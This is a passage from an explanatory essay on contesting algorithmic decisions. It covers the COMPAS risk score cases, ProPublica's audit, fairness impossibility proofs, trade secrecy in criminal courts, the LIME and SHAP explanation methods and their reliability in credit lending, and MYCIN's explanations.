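The two decisions still conflict despite these differences. Like the teachers, Loomis could not recalculate his score. He would have had a much better case if the Wisconsin court had asked whether he could test the result himself, as the Texas judge asked about the teachers. But neither court's ruling binds the other.

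### A prisoner who found the error

The Wisconsin court assumed that a person who can see the answers behind a score can get mistakes corrected. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, found a mistake but could not get anyone to correct it. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he wrote to for help, tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

Rodríguez had been in prison for 26 years, since he was sixteen, for his part in a robbery in which an employee died. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

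The error was in question 19, which asks whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". The staff member who filled in Rodríguez's form had ticked "yes". Rodríguez did not know how the questions were weighted, so he compared his form with those of other prisoners and found one that differed only on that question. Another prisoner then had his answer to it changed from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1.

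This was good evidence that the answer mattered, though it didn't prove how far Rodríguez's own score would fall. He could gather it only because he had served long enough to know men with similar records who would show him their forms. The answer to Question 19 is also harder to dispute than a number of arrests, which court records can settle, because the answer is an evaluator's opinion of how someone "appears."

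In September 2016 the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change before Rodríguez's next hearing, but nobody changed it. Rodríguez filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went back to the board with the same score.

In a newspaper article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Wexler stresses that the prisoner couldn't explain the effect of the error without knowing the weights. Secrecy certainly made his case harder to prove. But the coordinator had already accepted that the answer was wrong, and the prisoner still needed someone to rerun the program, which publishing the formula would not have given him.

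### ProPublica's audit

Loomis and Rodríguez each disputed his own score. In May 2016, two months before the Wisconsin ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS scores for thousands of people. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial and looked up who was later arrested for a new offence.

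The main comparison covers 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A false positive is someone who scored 5 or more but did not reoffend, and a false negative is someone who scored below 5 but did.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
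| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives, as a share of those who did not reoffend | **45%** | **23%** |
| False negatives, as a share of those who reoffended | **28%** | **48%** |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score, and about three times as likely to have a high score.

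Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. The company relied on the comparison in the table's last row, where a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants, so a judge could read it the same way for both. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to defendants whom COMPAS had wrongly marked as future criminals.

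The audit also had faults. The reporters matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and in a sample of 400 they found that nearly 4 per cent of the matches were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious mistake in how ProPublica had built its dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. This changes the last row of the table but has little effect on the two rows above it. The false positive rate, for example, covers only people who did not reoffend, so extra reoffenders in the data hardly alter it.

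ProPublica did this with only the scores, the defendants' race and what happened to them afterwards, without seeing the weights or any explanation of a score. Auditing outcomes can therefore get around trade secrecy, and New York City has since required bias audits for some hiring software. But auditors need outcomes they can observe. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and no later event shows whether a Houston teacher was "ineffective". Rodríguez also could not have learned from ProPublica's figures that someone had ticked the wrong box on his form.

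### Why both kinds of fairness cannot hold at once

ProPublica and Northpointe were both largely right about the numbers, and mathematicians soon showed why. Suppose a tool labels people in two groups of 100, A and B, as high or low risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those labelled low risk. Each label therefore corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, a property called calibration. But more people in group A reoffend, so more people in group A are labelled high risk.

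| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Low-risk label | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Total who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50, or **60%** | 10 of 70, or **14%** |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50, or **10%** | 15 of 30, or **50%** |

The error rates differ in the same direction as those in Broward County, though the tool treats the labels identically. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this:

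False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and v is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. For group A this gives 1 × 2/3 × 0.9, or 60 per cent. If two groups have the same v but different base rates, the formula can't give both the same pair of error rates. In the Broward County data the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

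A designer could equalise the error rates instead. Suppose that in both groups the tool gave the high-risk label to 80 per cent of reoffenders and 20 per cent of everyone else. In group A, 50 people would get the label and 40 of them, or 80 per cent, would reoffend. In group B, 38 would get it and 24 of them, or 63 per cent, would reoffend. The label would then indicate a higher risk in group A than in group B, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the groups differently.

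Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. In a calibrated system, the average score of the whole group equals its base rate, so

x(1 − p) + yp = p, which is the same as x = p(1 + x − y).

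If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the second equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means the system predicts perfectly. This result applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgment. Approximate fairness on all these measures is possible only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

The proof doesn't establish which kind of fairness matters more, because that depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova shows that unequal error rates do the most obvious harm when a high score brings a harsher penalty. With some tools, a high score brings more help instead. The proof also doesn't establish that the base rates measure crime accurately. They count arrests, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a calibrated score will reproduce the difference.

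### Simple models that match COMPAS

Rudin uses COMPAS as one of her main examples in arguing for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. If a simple public model predicts as well as a secret one, a court gains nothing by accepting the secrecy. In her separate opinion in *Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests did as well as COMPAS.

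Rudin gives an even shorter model, which an algorithm found by searching for accurate sets of rules. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The model is about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in the journal *Science Advances* that age and number of previous convictions were enough to match COMPAS's accuracy.

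Northpointe, by then renamed Equivant, disputed that study. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* argues that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their model on the same data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. The warning is fair, but a model with only two inputs can't closely fit the quirks of several thousand cases. The company also denied the study's statement that COMPAS used 137 inputs to predict risk. It said that most of those questions concerned a person's needs and that the risk score used only six.

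If that is right, it supports Rudin's argument more than the company's. A formula with six inputs could fit on a page of the background report, and Loomis could have worked out his own score. The company's decision to keep the model secret was a bigger obstacle for him than the model's complexity.

A model doesn't have to be very accurate to match COMPAS. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked a random pair of defendants in the right order about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simple model also has the same conflict between calibration and equal error rates. But it would have let Rodríguez show immediately how question 19 affected his score.

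### When a transparent model costs too much

Simple models don't do as well everywhere. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) use an economic model to study when a regulator should insist on simple models. A lender builds a prediction model and wants profit. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between ethnic groups, but can't take in a model with thousands of settings. She can either allow only models simple enough to read in full, or allow complex ones and set limits on a short summary of how they behave.

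Requiring simple models brings the lender's choices closer to what the regulator wants, but makes the predictions worse for both of them. The paper proves that this can be the best policy only when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the difference between what she and the lender want. In practice, this usually means that their aims are far apart or that a simple model loses little accuracy. Otherwise, the regulator does better by allowing complex models and checking the right summary of them.

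Many explanation tools summarise the features that best account for a model's behaviour on average. Blattner and colleagues call this an agnostic explainer and find it generally inefficient, because the disagreement between lender and regulator may concern other features. A targeted explainer covers the features most closely connected with that disagreement. For instance, if the regulator worries about ethnic gaps, the explainer reports how the model uses the features that differ most between groups.

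They tested the idea on credit records, using a model with more than 500 features trained on over 200,000 borrowers. Without limits, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants. Limits based on an agnostic explainer cut the gap to 0.9 points, and limits based on a targeted one cut it almost to zero, while the model still predicted risk well. Restricting the lender to a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

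This conflicts with Rudin less directly than it may seem, because under the theory itself, transparent models are preferable where they lose little accuracy. The evidence on COMPAS suggests that predicting arrests is such a case. In the credit data, transparency seems to reduce accuracy more, at least for the very simple model the researchers tried.

The bigger difference is whom each approach serves. In the economic model, the regulator and the lender matter, and nobody tries to contest a refusal. A targeted audit could remove the ethnic gap entirely and still leave the woman in the loan example unable to find the late payment falsely recorded against her. It also needs a regulator who wants to look for the gap, and American lenders have had less reason to expect one since the CFPB dropped the effects test in 2026.

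### Trade secrets after Loomis

Companies used trade secrecy in criminal cases before the dispute over COMPAS. Wexler traces the practice to the 1990s, when makers of DNA testing kits began refusing to disclose details to defendants. By 2017, courts in at least ten states had let makers of DNA analysis software do the same. A Pennsylvania judge denied Michael Robinson, who faced the death penalty, access to the code of one such program, TrueAllele. The developer had argued that competitors could copy the code and put the company out of business. A jury later acquitted Robinson despite the DNA evidence.

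That fear is less convincing given the success of TrueAllele's main rival, STRmix. STRmix's developer lets defence experts examine its code under a protective order, a court order that forbids them to pass it on, and still claimed 54 per cent of the American market. Access can also reveal hidden features. When a federal judge made New York City's medical examiner hand over the code of its own DNA program, the experts who read it found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

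In her 2018 law review article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise any special privilege for trade secrets. Protective orders already guard business secrets in civil lawsuits, and she sees no reason to give a criminal defendant less access than a commercial rival would get. If someone leaks the code despite such an order, the company can sue. European courts have faced similar claims of secrecy under the GDPR.

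Because the Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case, American law has developed piecemeal. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) urged the federal government to adopt binding standards for its own systems and for programmes it funds. Designers would have to choose methods that the people affected could understand, and keep records that let them reproduce any challenged decision. The record-keeping requirement would have answered the Houston judge's main objection. But the proposal built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

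In August 2025 the federal courts' rules committee published a draft rule that would hold machine-produced evidence to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert witness. The rule would not have helped Loomis even if Wisconsin had adopted it, because the state's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. For people in his position, the right to test a secret score still depends heavily on which court hears the case and how much the judge thinks the score mattered.

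Public agencies can demand access when they buy software, without waiting for the courts. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies address contestability at that stage. Houston's school district had agreed to use a system whose code it could not see. The district gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but that was too little for anyone to verify a score.

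## LIME and SHAP, which explain a prediction by weighting its inputs

Many lenders now use models that combine hundreds of features, and publishing the formula for one would tell an applicant almost nothing. Developers often explain the outputs of such models with feature attribution. The two best-known methods are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. In their basic forms, both require running the model many times but not understanding its inner workings.

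### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that even a complicated model may behave simply close to a single case, just as a curve looks almost straight from close up. LIME has five steps:

1. Describe the case in parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
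2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing some of the parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple linear formula with only a few parts to the weighted results. The numbers in this formula are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME searches for the simple formula g with the lowest value of

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

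Here f(z) is the model's output for the copy z, g(z) is the simple formula's output, and π(z) is the copy's weight, which shrinks with distance from the original at a rate the user chooses. The last term, Ω(g), is a penalty that keeps the formula short.

For data in a table, the software can vary the figures instead of removing them. With the bank's formula from the worked example, it would recover the formula's numbers, such as −30 points per late payment. With a complex model, the numbers hold only for cases similar to the applicant's, and if the model is highly non-linear even among those cases, no linear formula will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The choice of parts also matters, because no patch of an image can explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro".

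Because LIME generates its copies of a case at random, two runs on the same case can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a profit among the people who earned it together. It treats the features as the people and the gap between the applicant's score and the average score as the profit.

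Imagine starting with an average applicant and switching one feature at a time to the real applicant's value, noting how far the score moves at each switch. The Shapley value of a feature is its average movement over every possible order of switching:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include feature i. There are n features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have average values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

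The order makes no difference in the bank's formula because each feature adds its own points, so a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. For the woman in the example, the values are −40 for income, −20 for debt, −50 for residence and −30 for late payments. They add up to −140, the difference between her score of 510 and the average of 650. The reason-code method that compares her with the average for all applicants produces the same numbers, so a lender that uses that method with a points formula is already calculating SHAP values.

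The order matters when features interact. Suppose the bank subtracts another 20 points when an applicant has both a debt above 10 thousand and at least two late payments. The average applicant has neither, but the bank's file shows both for the woman in the example, so her score falls to 490. If her debt is switched before her late payments, the penalty appears only at the second switch, and all 20 points are attributed to late payments. In the reverse order, they are attributed to debt. Debt comes before late payments in half of the possible orders, so SHAP attributes 10 points to each feature. Her SHAP values become −40 for income, −30 for debt, −50 for residence and −40 for late payments, which add up to the new gap of 160.

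That even split is a reasonable way to divide the penalty, but it doesn't measure how much the false late payment lowered her score. Without that entry she would regain its 30 points and avoid the whole penalty, so her score would rise by 50 to 540 and the bank would approve the loan. Someone who read the −40 as the full effect of the false late payment would expect a score of 530 and another refusal. The split also depends on the reference applicant. Comparing her with someone who had low debt but two late payments would assign the entire penalty to her debt.

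Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley value by three properties:

- Local accuracy: the values add up to the difference between this output and the average output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets a value of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its value does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee use a 1985 result in game theory to prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME's usual settings can violate local accuracy or consistency, but they also show that LIME produces Shapley values when it weights the altered copies of the input in a particular way.

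Credit-scoring researchers still rely on this argument. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) states that the three properties ensure that SHAP's explanations are fair and reliable. That claim is too strong. The properties determine how to divide the gap, but a correct division can still mislead someone who wants to know what would have changed the result, as the example of the applicant with a −40 and a 50-point error shows.

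The proof also doesn't define what it means for a feature to be "absent". Interventional SHAP replaces an absent feature with values from other people's records, regardless of the applicant's remaining features. Conditional SHAP uses values typical of people who resemble her on those remaining features. Suppose a model uses only late payments, but people with high debt tend to pay late. Interventional SHAP gives debt a value of zero, while conditional SHAP gives it a nonzero value because knowing someone's debt helps predict their score.

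According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions can contradict each other on credit data, where features such as age and account balance are often closely related. The paper recommends the interventional version as the default. American lenders also have a legal reason to prefer it, because the reasons they give under Regulation B must be factors they actually considered or scored.

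Computing exact SHAP values is also difficult in general. A model with 652 features has 2^652 possible sets of features, a 197-digit number, so most software estimates the values from a sample. For models built from decision trees, which are common in lending, TreeSHAP calculates them exactly and quickly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore describes tabular data as SHAP's strongest use.

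### What developers learned from them

Ribeiro and colleagues first used LIME to find faults in models. They had trained a classifier to tell internet posts about atheism from those about Christianity, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

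On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the irrelevant words, was right 69.0 per cent of the time. But the second version scored lower than the first on the original posts, at 88.6 per cent, so a developer using the usual accuracy test would have chosen the first. People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, were good at picking the better classifier when they saw explanations from both.

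In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, with snow behind every wolf and none behind the huskies. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of the images LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test was small, and the planted fault was easy to recognise once LIME highlighted the snow.

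Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on simple models that they had trained to use at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features LIME should find. It found more than 90 per cent of them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well LIME works on models that use hundreds of features.

A developer can also tolerate some wrong explanations, because she can check them. If LIME suggests that a model relies on snow, she can test the model on photographs of huskies in snow, and if the explanation was wrong, she has only lost some time. An applicant with a refusal letter cannot test the model, so the explanation has to be right the first time.

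### Sanity checks for explanations of images

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found a way to test explanations without knowing the correct explanation. They examined methods that produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They reasoned that if a map explains a model, it should change when the model changes.

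The first test replaced the settings of trained neural networks with random numbers, working back layer by layer from the output until nothing the networks had learned was left. The second compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks trained on shuffled labels memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but could only guess on new images.

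Two methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed both tests. The plain gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, while GradCAM finds influential regions from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised.

The results for some methods were harder to judge. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its map even after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the prediction and which against. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a later review, notes that for some methods the numerical measures showed a change that was hard to see in the maps.

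Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Some maps looked strikingly similar to that output. A map that outlines a bird is convincing because people also look at the bird, but it may contain no information about how the model recognised the bird.

These failures don't directly apply to SHAP on credit data, which has no outlines to trace. If the bank changed the weights in its formula, the SHAP values would change too. But passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, because a method can respond to changes in a model and still describe the model wrongly.

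### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

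The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. One came from COMPAS, with seven features per defendant, and another contained 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each. They measured whether two methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the German loan data. For news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top words.

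The results for images depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP ranked large patches of an image similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

The methods sometimes disagree because LIME measures the effect of one more unit of an input, while SHAP measures how much each input moves the applicant's score from the average. For the bank's original formula, LIME ranks late payments first, at 30 points each, while SHAP ranks length of residence first, at 50 points. LIME's ranking also depends on the units. If the bank measured debt in tens of thousands, debt would rank first, at 50 points per unit.

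Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. A bank with conflicting explanations could choose whichever suited it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one of several ways to check a model, and proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would make developers' work easier, but methods that agree can still be unfaithful to the model, because they can share a mistake.

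A single method can also give different results when a lender changes its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes 100 models that predict credit card default. The customer's credit limit had the highest average SHAP value in 96 of them and the second highest in the other 4. But one feature about past repayments had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. A refusal letter that lists four reasons would rarely include a feature ranked that low, so the stability of the top ranks matters more for these letters. However, the rankings use averages over many customers, and the reasons for one person could vary more.

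The type of model makes a bigger difference. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP rankings from models that make equivalent predictions. Six variants of linear model agreed well with one another, with average rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.83, but their agreement with tree models was only 0.39 to 0.47. Models can use inputs differently and still reach the same prediction, so this disagreement need not be a fault in SHAP. Two banks could therefore refuse the same applicant on the same data and truthfully give her different reasons.

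### Different models with the same SHAP values

Suppose an applicant with an income of 30 thousand wants to know whether earning more would help. One bank's score rises by 4 points for every extra thousand. At another bank, the score falls by 10 points between 30 and 35 thousand, then rises by 50 points between 35 and 40 thousand. At both banks, someone with 40 thousand scores 40 points more than her. With that person as the baseline, her SHAP value for income is −40 at either bank. Yet a raise of 5 thousand would gain her 20 points at the first bank and lose her 10 at the second.

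Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when features do not interact, each gets the value it would have on its own. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include some with enough bends, which is true of neural networks.

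Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model would respond to a change in a feature. Raising a feature with a positive value may not raise the output, and a feature with a value of zero may still affect it. Because the attributions are calculated by comparison with a baseline, they depend on how the model treats inputs very different from the applicant's, while she wants to know how it treats inputs close to hers.

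The theorem is a worst-case result that requires a rule to work for every model in the class, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most lending models. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in a theoretical analysis of random polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. A lender can also rule out the second bank's model by building one in which the score never falls as income rises.

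*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that attributing an output to single features fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that attribute an output to groups of features.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to test it. To learn whether a raise would help, the bank can increase the income in the application and see how the score changes. This takes more effort if the question involves many features at once, but nobody has to infer the answer from an attribution.

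### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

The most detailed test on lending is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), by FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school. They used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012, and built four models to predict serious default within two years. Two relatively simple models, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a probability) and a small neural network, used 44 features. Two complex models, a set of decision trees and a larger neural network, used 652. The tree model rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 87 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the logistic regression.

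The researchers selected 3,000 applicants whose default risk was above 10 per cent according to the tree model, and treated them as refused. Five companies that sell explanation tools named the four features most responsible for each refusal. The researchers did the same with four free versions of SHAP and LIME, making nine sets of answers in total.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusal, so the study tested fidelity, its word for faithfulness, indirectly. The first test looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If the model accepted that applicant, something else must have caused the refusal. The second test changed the four features in the refused applicant's favour and recalculated her risk. For comparison, the study also ran both tests on randomly chosen features.

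The table gives the averages for the three LIME tools and for the four SHAP tools that ranked features by how much they raised the applicant's risk.

| | SHAP, complex models | LIME, complex models | Random features, complex models | SHAP, logistic regression | LIME, logistic regression | Random features, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants accepted (lower is better) | **4%** | 28% | 33% | **9%** | 18% | 27% |
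| Change in predicted risk, in percentage points | **−4** | +1 | 0 | −7 | **−12** | +1 |
| Refused applicants accepted after the change | **13%** | 3% | 2% | 9% | **16%** | 2% |

On the complex models, these SHAP tools clearly passed, but LIME did little better than chance. Changing the features LIME named even raised the predicted risk slightly. On the logistic regression, LIME did well and beat SHAP in the second test, probably because a linear approximation suits a nearly linear model.

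Results also depended on how a company used a method. Two other SHAP tools did worse on the complex models. They ranked features by the size of their effect, whether it helped or harmed the applicant, so such a tool can list something in her favour as a reason for refusing her. Two of the three LIME tools ranked features the same way, which may explain part of LIME's poor result. But even the best LIME tool found matching applicants whom the complex models accepted 20 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent for the worst of the four leading SHAP tools.

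These results are a partial answer to the impossibility theorems. SHAP isn't guaranteed to be informative about every model, but on these lending models the features it identified mattered more than random features and more than the features most closely correlated with them. A lender still has to test its own model, because SHAP's success on one model doesn't show that it will work on another.

Improving the features named by even the best SHAP tool brought only 15 per cent of refused applicants below the threshold. Many applicants were far above it, and each feature has a small effect in a model with 652 of them. The features a tool names often stand for a group of related ones. People who match on the four features in the first test tend to match on related ones too, whereas the second test changes only those four.

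#### Consistency

For the logistic regression, two of the leading SHAP tools each named four features per applicant, and on average 2.4 of them were the same. For the complex models, the average was 1.8 for these tools and 0.3 for two LIME tools. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to near-duplicate features, for example when one tool names payments 30 days late and another names payments 60 days late.

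Grouping such features helped, but less than the study's summary implies. With 14 groups based on what the features described, agreement between the SHAP tools on the complex models rose from 1.8 to about 2.3 out of four. It reached 3.1 when the researchers used four very broad groups, such as "mortgage" and "credit card", but with so few groups many tools would agree by chance.

The same tool also gave different reasons for different models. With the leading SHAP tools, 30 per cent of the reasons were the same for the two complex models, and 25 per cent were the same for the tree model and the logistic regression. The study does not treat this as a flaw, because a faithful tool should give different reasons if the models work differently.

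#### Usability

The study also tested recourse. Companies had to find changes, preferably no more than four, that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year. For the logistic regression, they suggested eight changes on average, which worked for 80 per cent of applicants. For the tree model, they suggested 62 changes, which worked for 36 per cent, and for the large neural network, 137 changes, which worked for 27 per cent.

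One company got the tree model to accept 98 per cent of applicants, but this took an average of 235 changes per applicant. About a quarter of the changes suggested for that model were larger than any the researchers had seen over a year in their data. An applicant could not act on such advice, even if the calculation was correct.

The reasons for a refusal and the suggested path to approval also had little in common. For more than a third of applicants assessed by the complex models, a company's suggestions included none of the four features it had named as reasons. In 1976, the Senate hoped that one list of reasons would both discourage discrimination and teach applicants how to improve. A lender that uses complex models may need a separate list for each purpose.

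### What this meant for refusal notices

The results weaken the claim that lenders cannot find specific reasons for a complex model's decisions. Some tools could find them, but others on the market could not, so lenders need to test whichever tool they use. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) suggests that regulators define the qualities to test for. The CFPB's 2022 circular stressed the need to validate such tools without specifying how, and the bureau withdrew it in 2025. Organisations can also manipulate the explanations they give to auditors.

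The researchers could not test how lenders turn a list of features into the reason codes that applicants read, because the credit bureau that supplied the data hid the names of some features. Their models had also gone through less testing and revision than a bank's own. They tested whether the reasons matched the model, but not whether the data were right. Even a perfectly faithful tool would still report the false late payment as counting against the woman in the example. There is also a proof that LIME cannot show a given decision to be wrong.

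FinRegLab also concludes that grouping related features is especially important with complex models, since four features out of hundreds explain little. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that adding up the SHAP values of a group's members doesn't always give the group's value. Suppose a bank deducts 30 points only from people who have had one payment 30 days late and another 60 days late, and who also have high debt. If the baseline is someone with none of these, SHAP gives each feature 10 points, so late payments total 20 and rank above debt. If the bank treats the two kinds of late payment as one feature from the start, late payments and debt get 15 points each.

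The same work calculates Shapley values directly for whole groups of features, comparing a refused applicant with people who passed. This comparison resembles one of the two baselines that Regulation B's commentary accepts. Calculating group values directly avoids the error in adding up individual values, but someone still has to decide which features belong together, and the example shows that this decision can change the leading reason.

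Explanation tools proved less useful for reducing discrimination. In an earlier paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report that dropping the features the tools identified as causing ethnic gaps made the models considerably less accurate and not much fairer. Automated searches for alternative models worked better because they took account of many features at once. FinRegLab found no tool that was best at every regulatory task.

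It also did not settle how much a notice should tell applicants about combinations of features. In one of its examples, late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the borrower owes $200,000 than when she owes $50,000. A letter that mentioned only late payments would leave out part of the reason. But if the letter also mentioned the balance, she might hurry to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on her other loans.

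## MYCIN, DARPA's programme and whether explanations help people

FinRegLab tested whether explanations matched a model, but not what people do after reading them. Researchers first faced that problem in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Doctors could interrupt it to ask about its reasoning.

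### How MYCIN explained its advice

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify a bacterium, it found the rules that could identify it and tried to establish whether their conditions held, either by applying further rules or by asking the doctor. It recorded every goal, rule and answer in a tree. The doctor could type WHY to see the goal behind a question, which MYCIN found by moving up the tree, or HOW to see the evidence for a conclusion, which it found by moving down.

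Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN had just asked whether a patient caught an infection in hospital:

1. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed Rule 037. Earlier steps had established that the organism was gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection had also begun outside hospital, the rule gave strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belonged to a family called Enterobacteriaceae.
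2. She typed WHY again, and MYCIN printed Rule 003, which uses the family to work out the exact organism.
3. She typed HOW about the oxygen finding. It came from Rule 027, which had given 0.8 to this answer and 0.2 to the alternative, that the organism lived only without oxygen.
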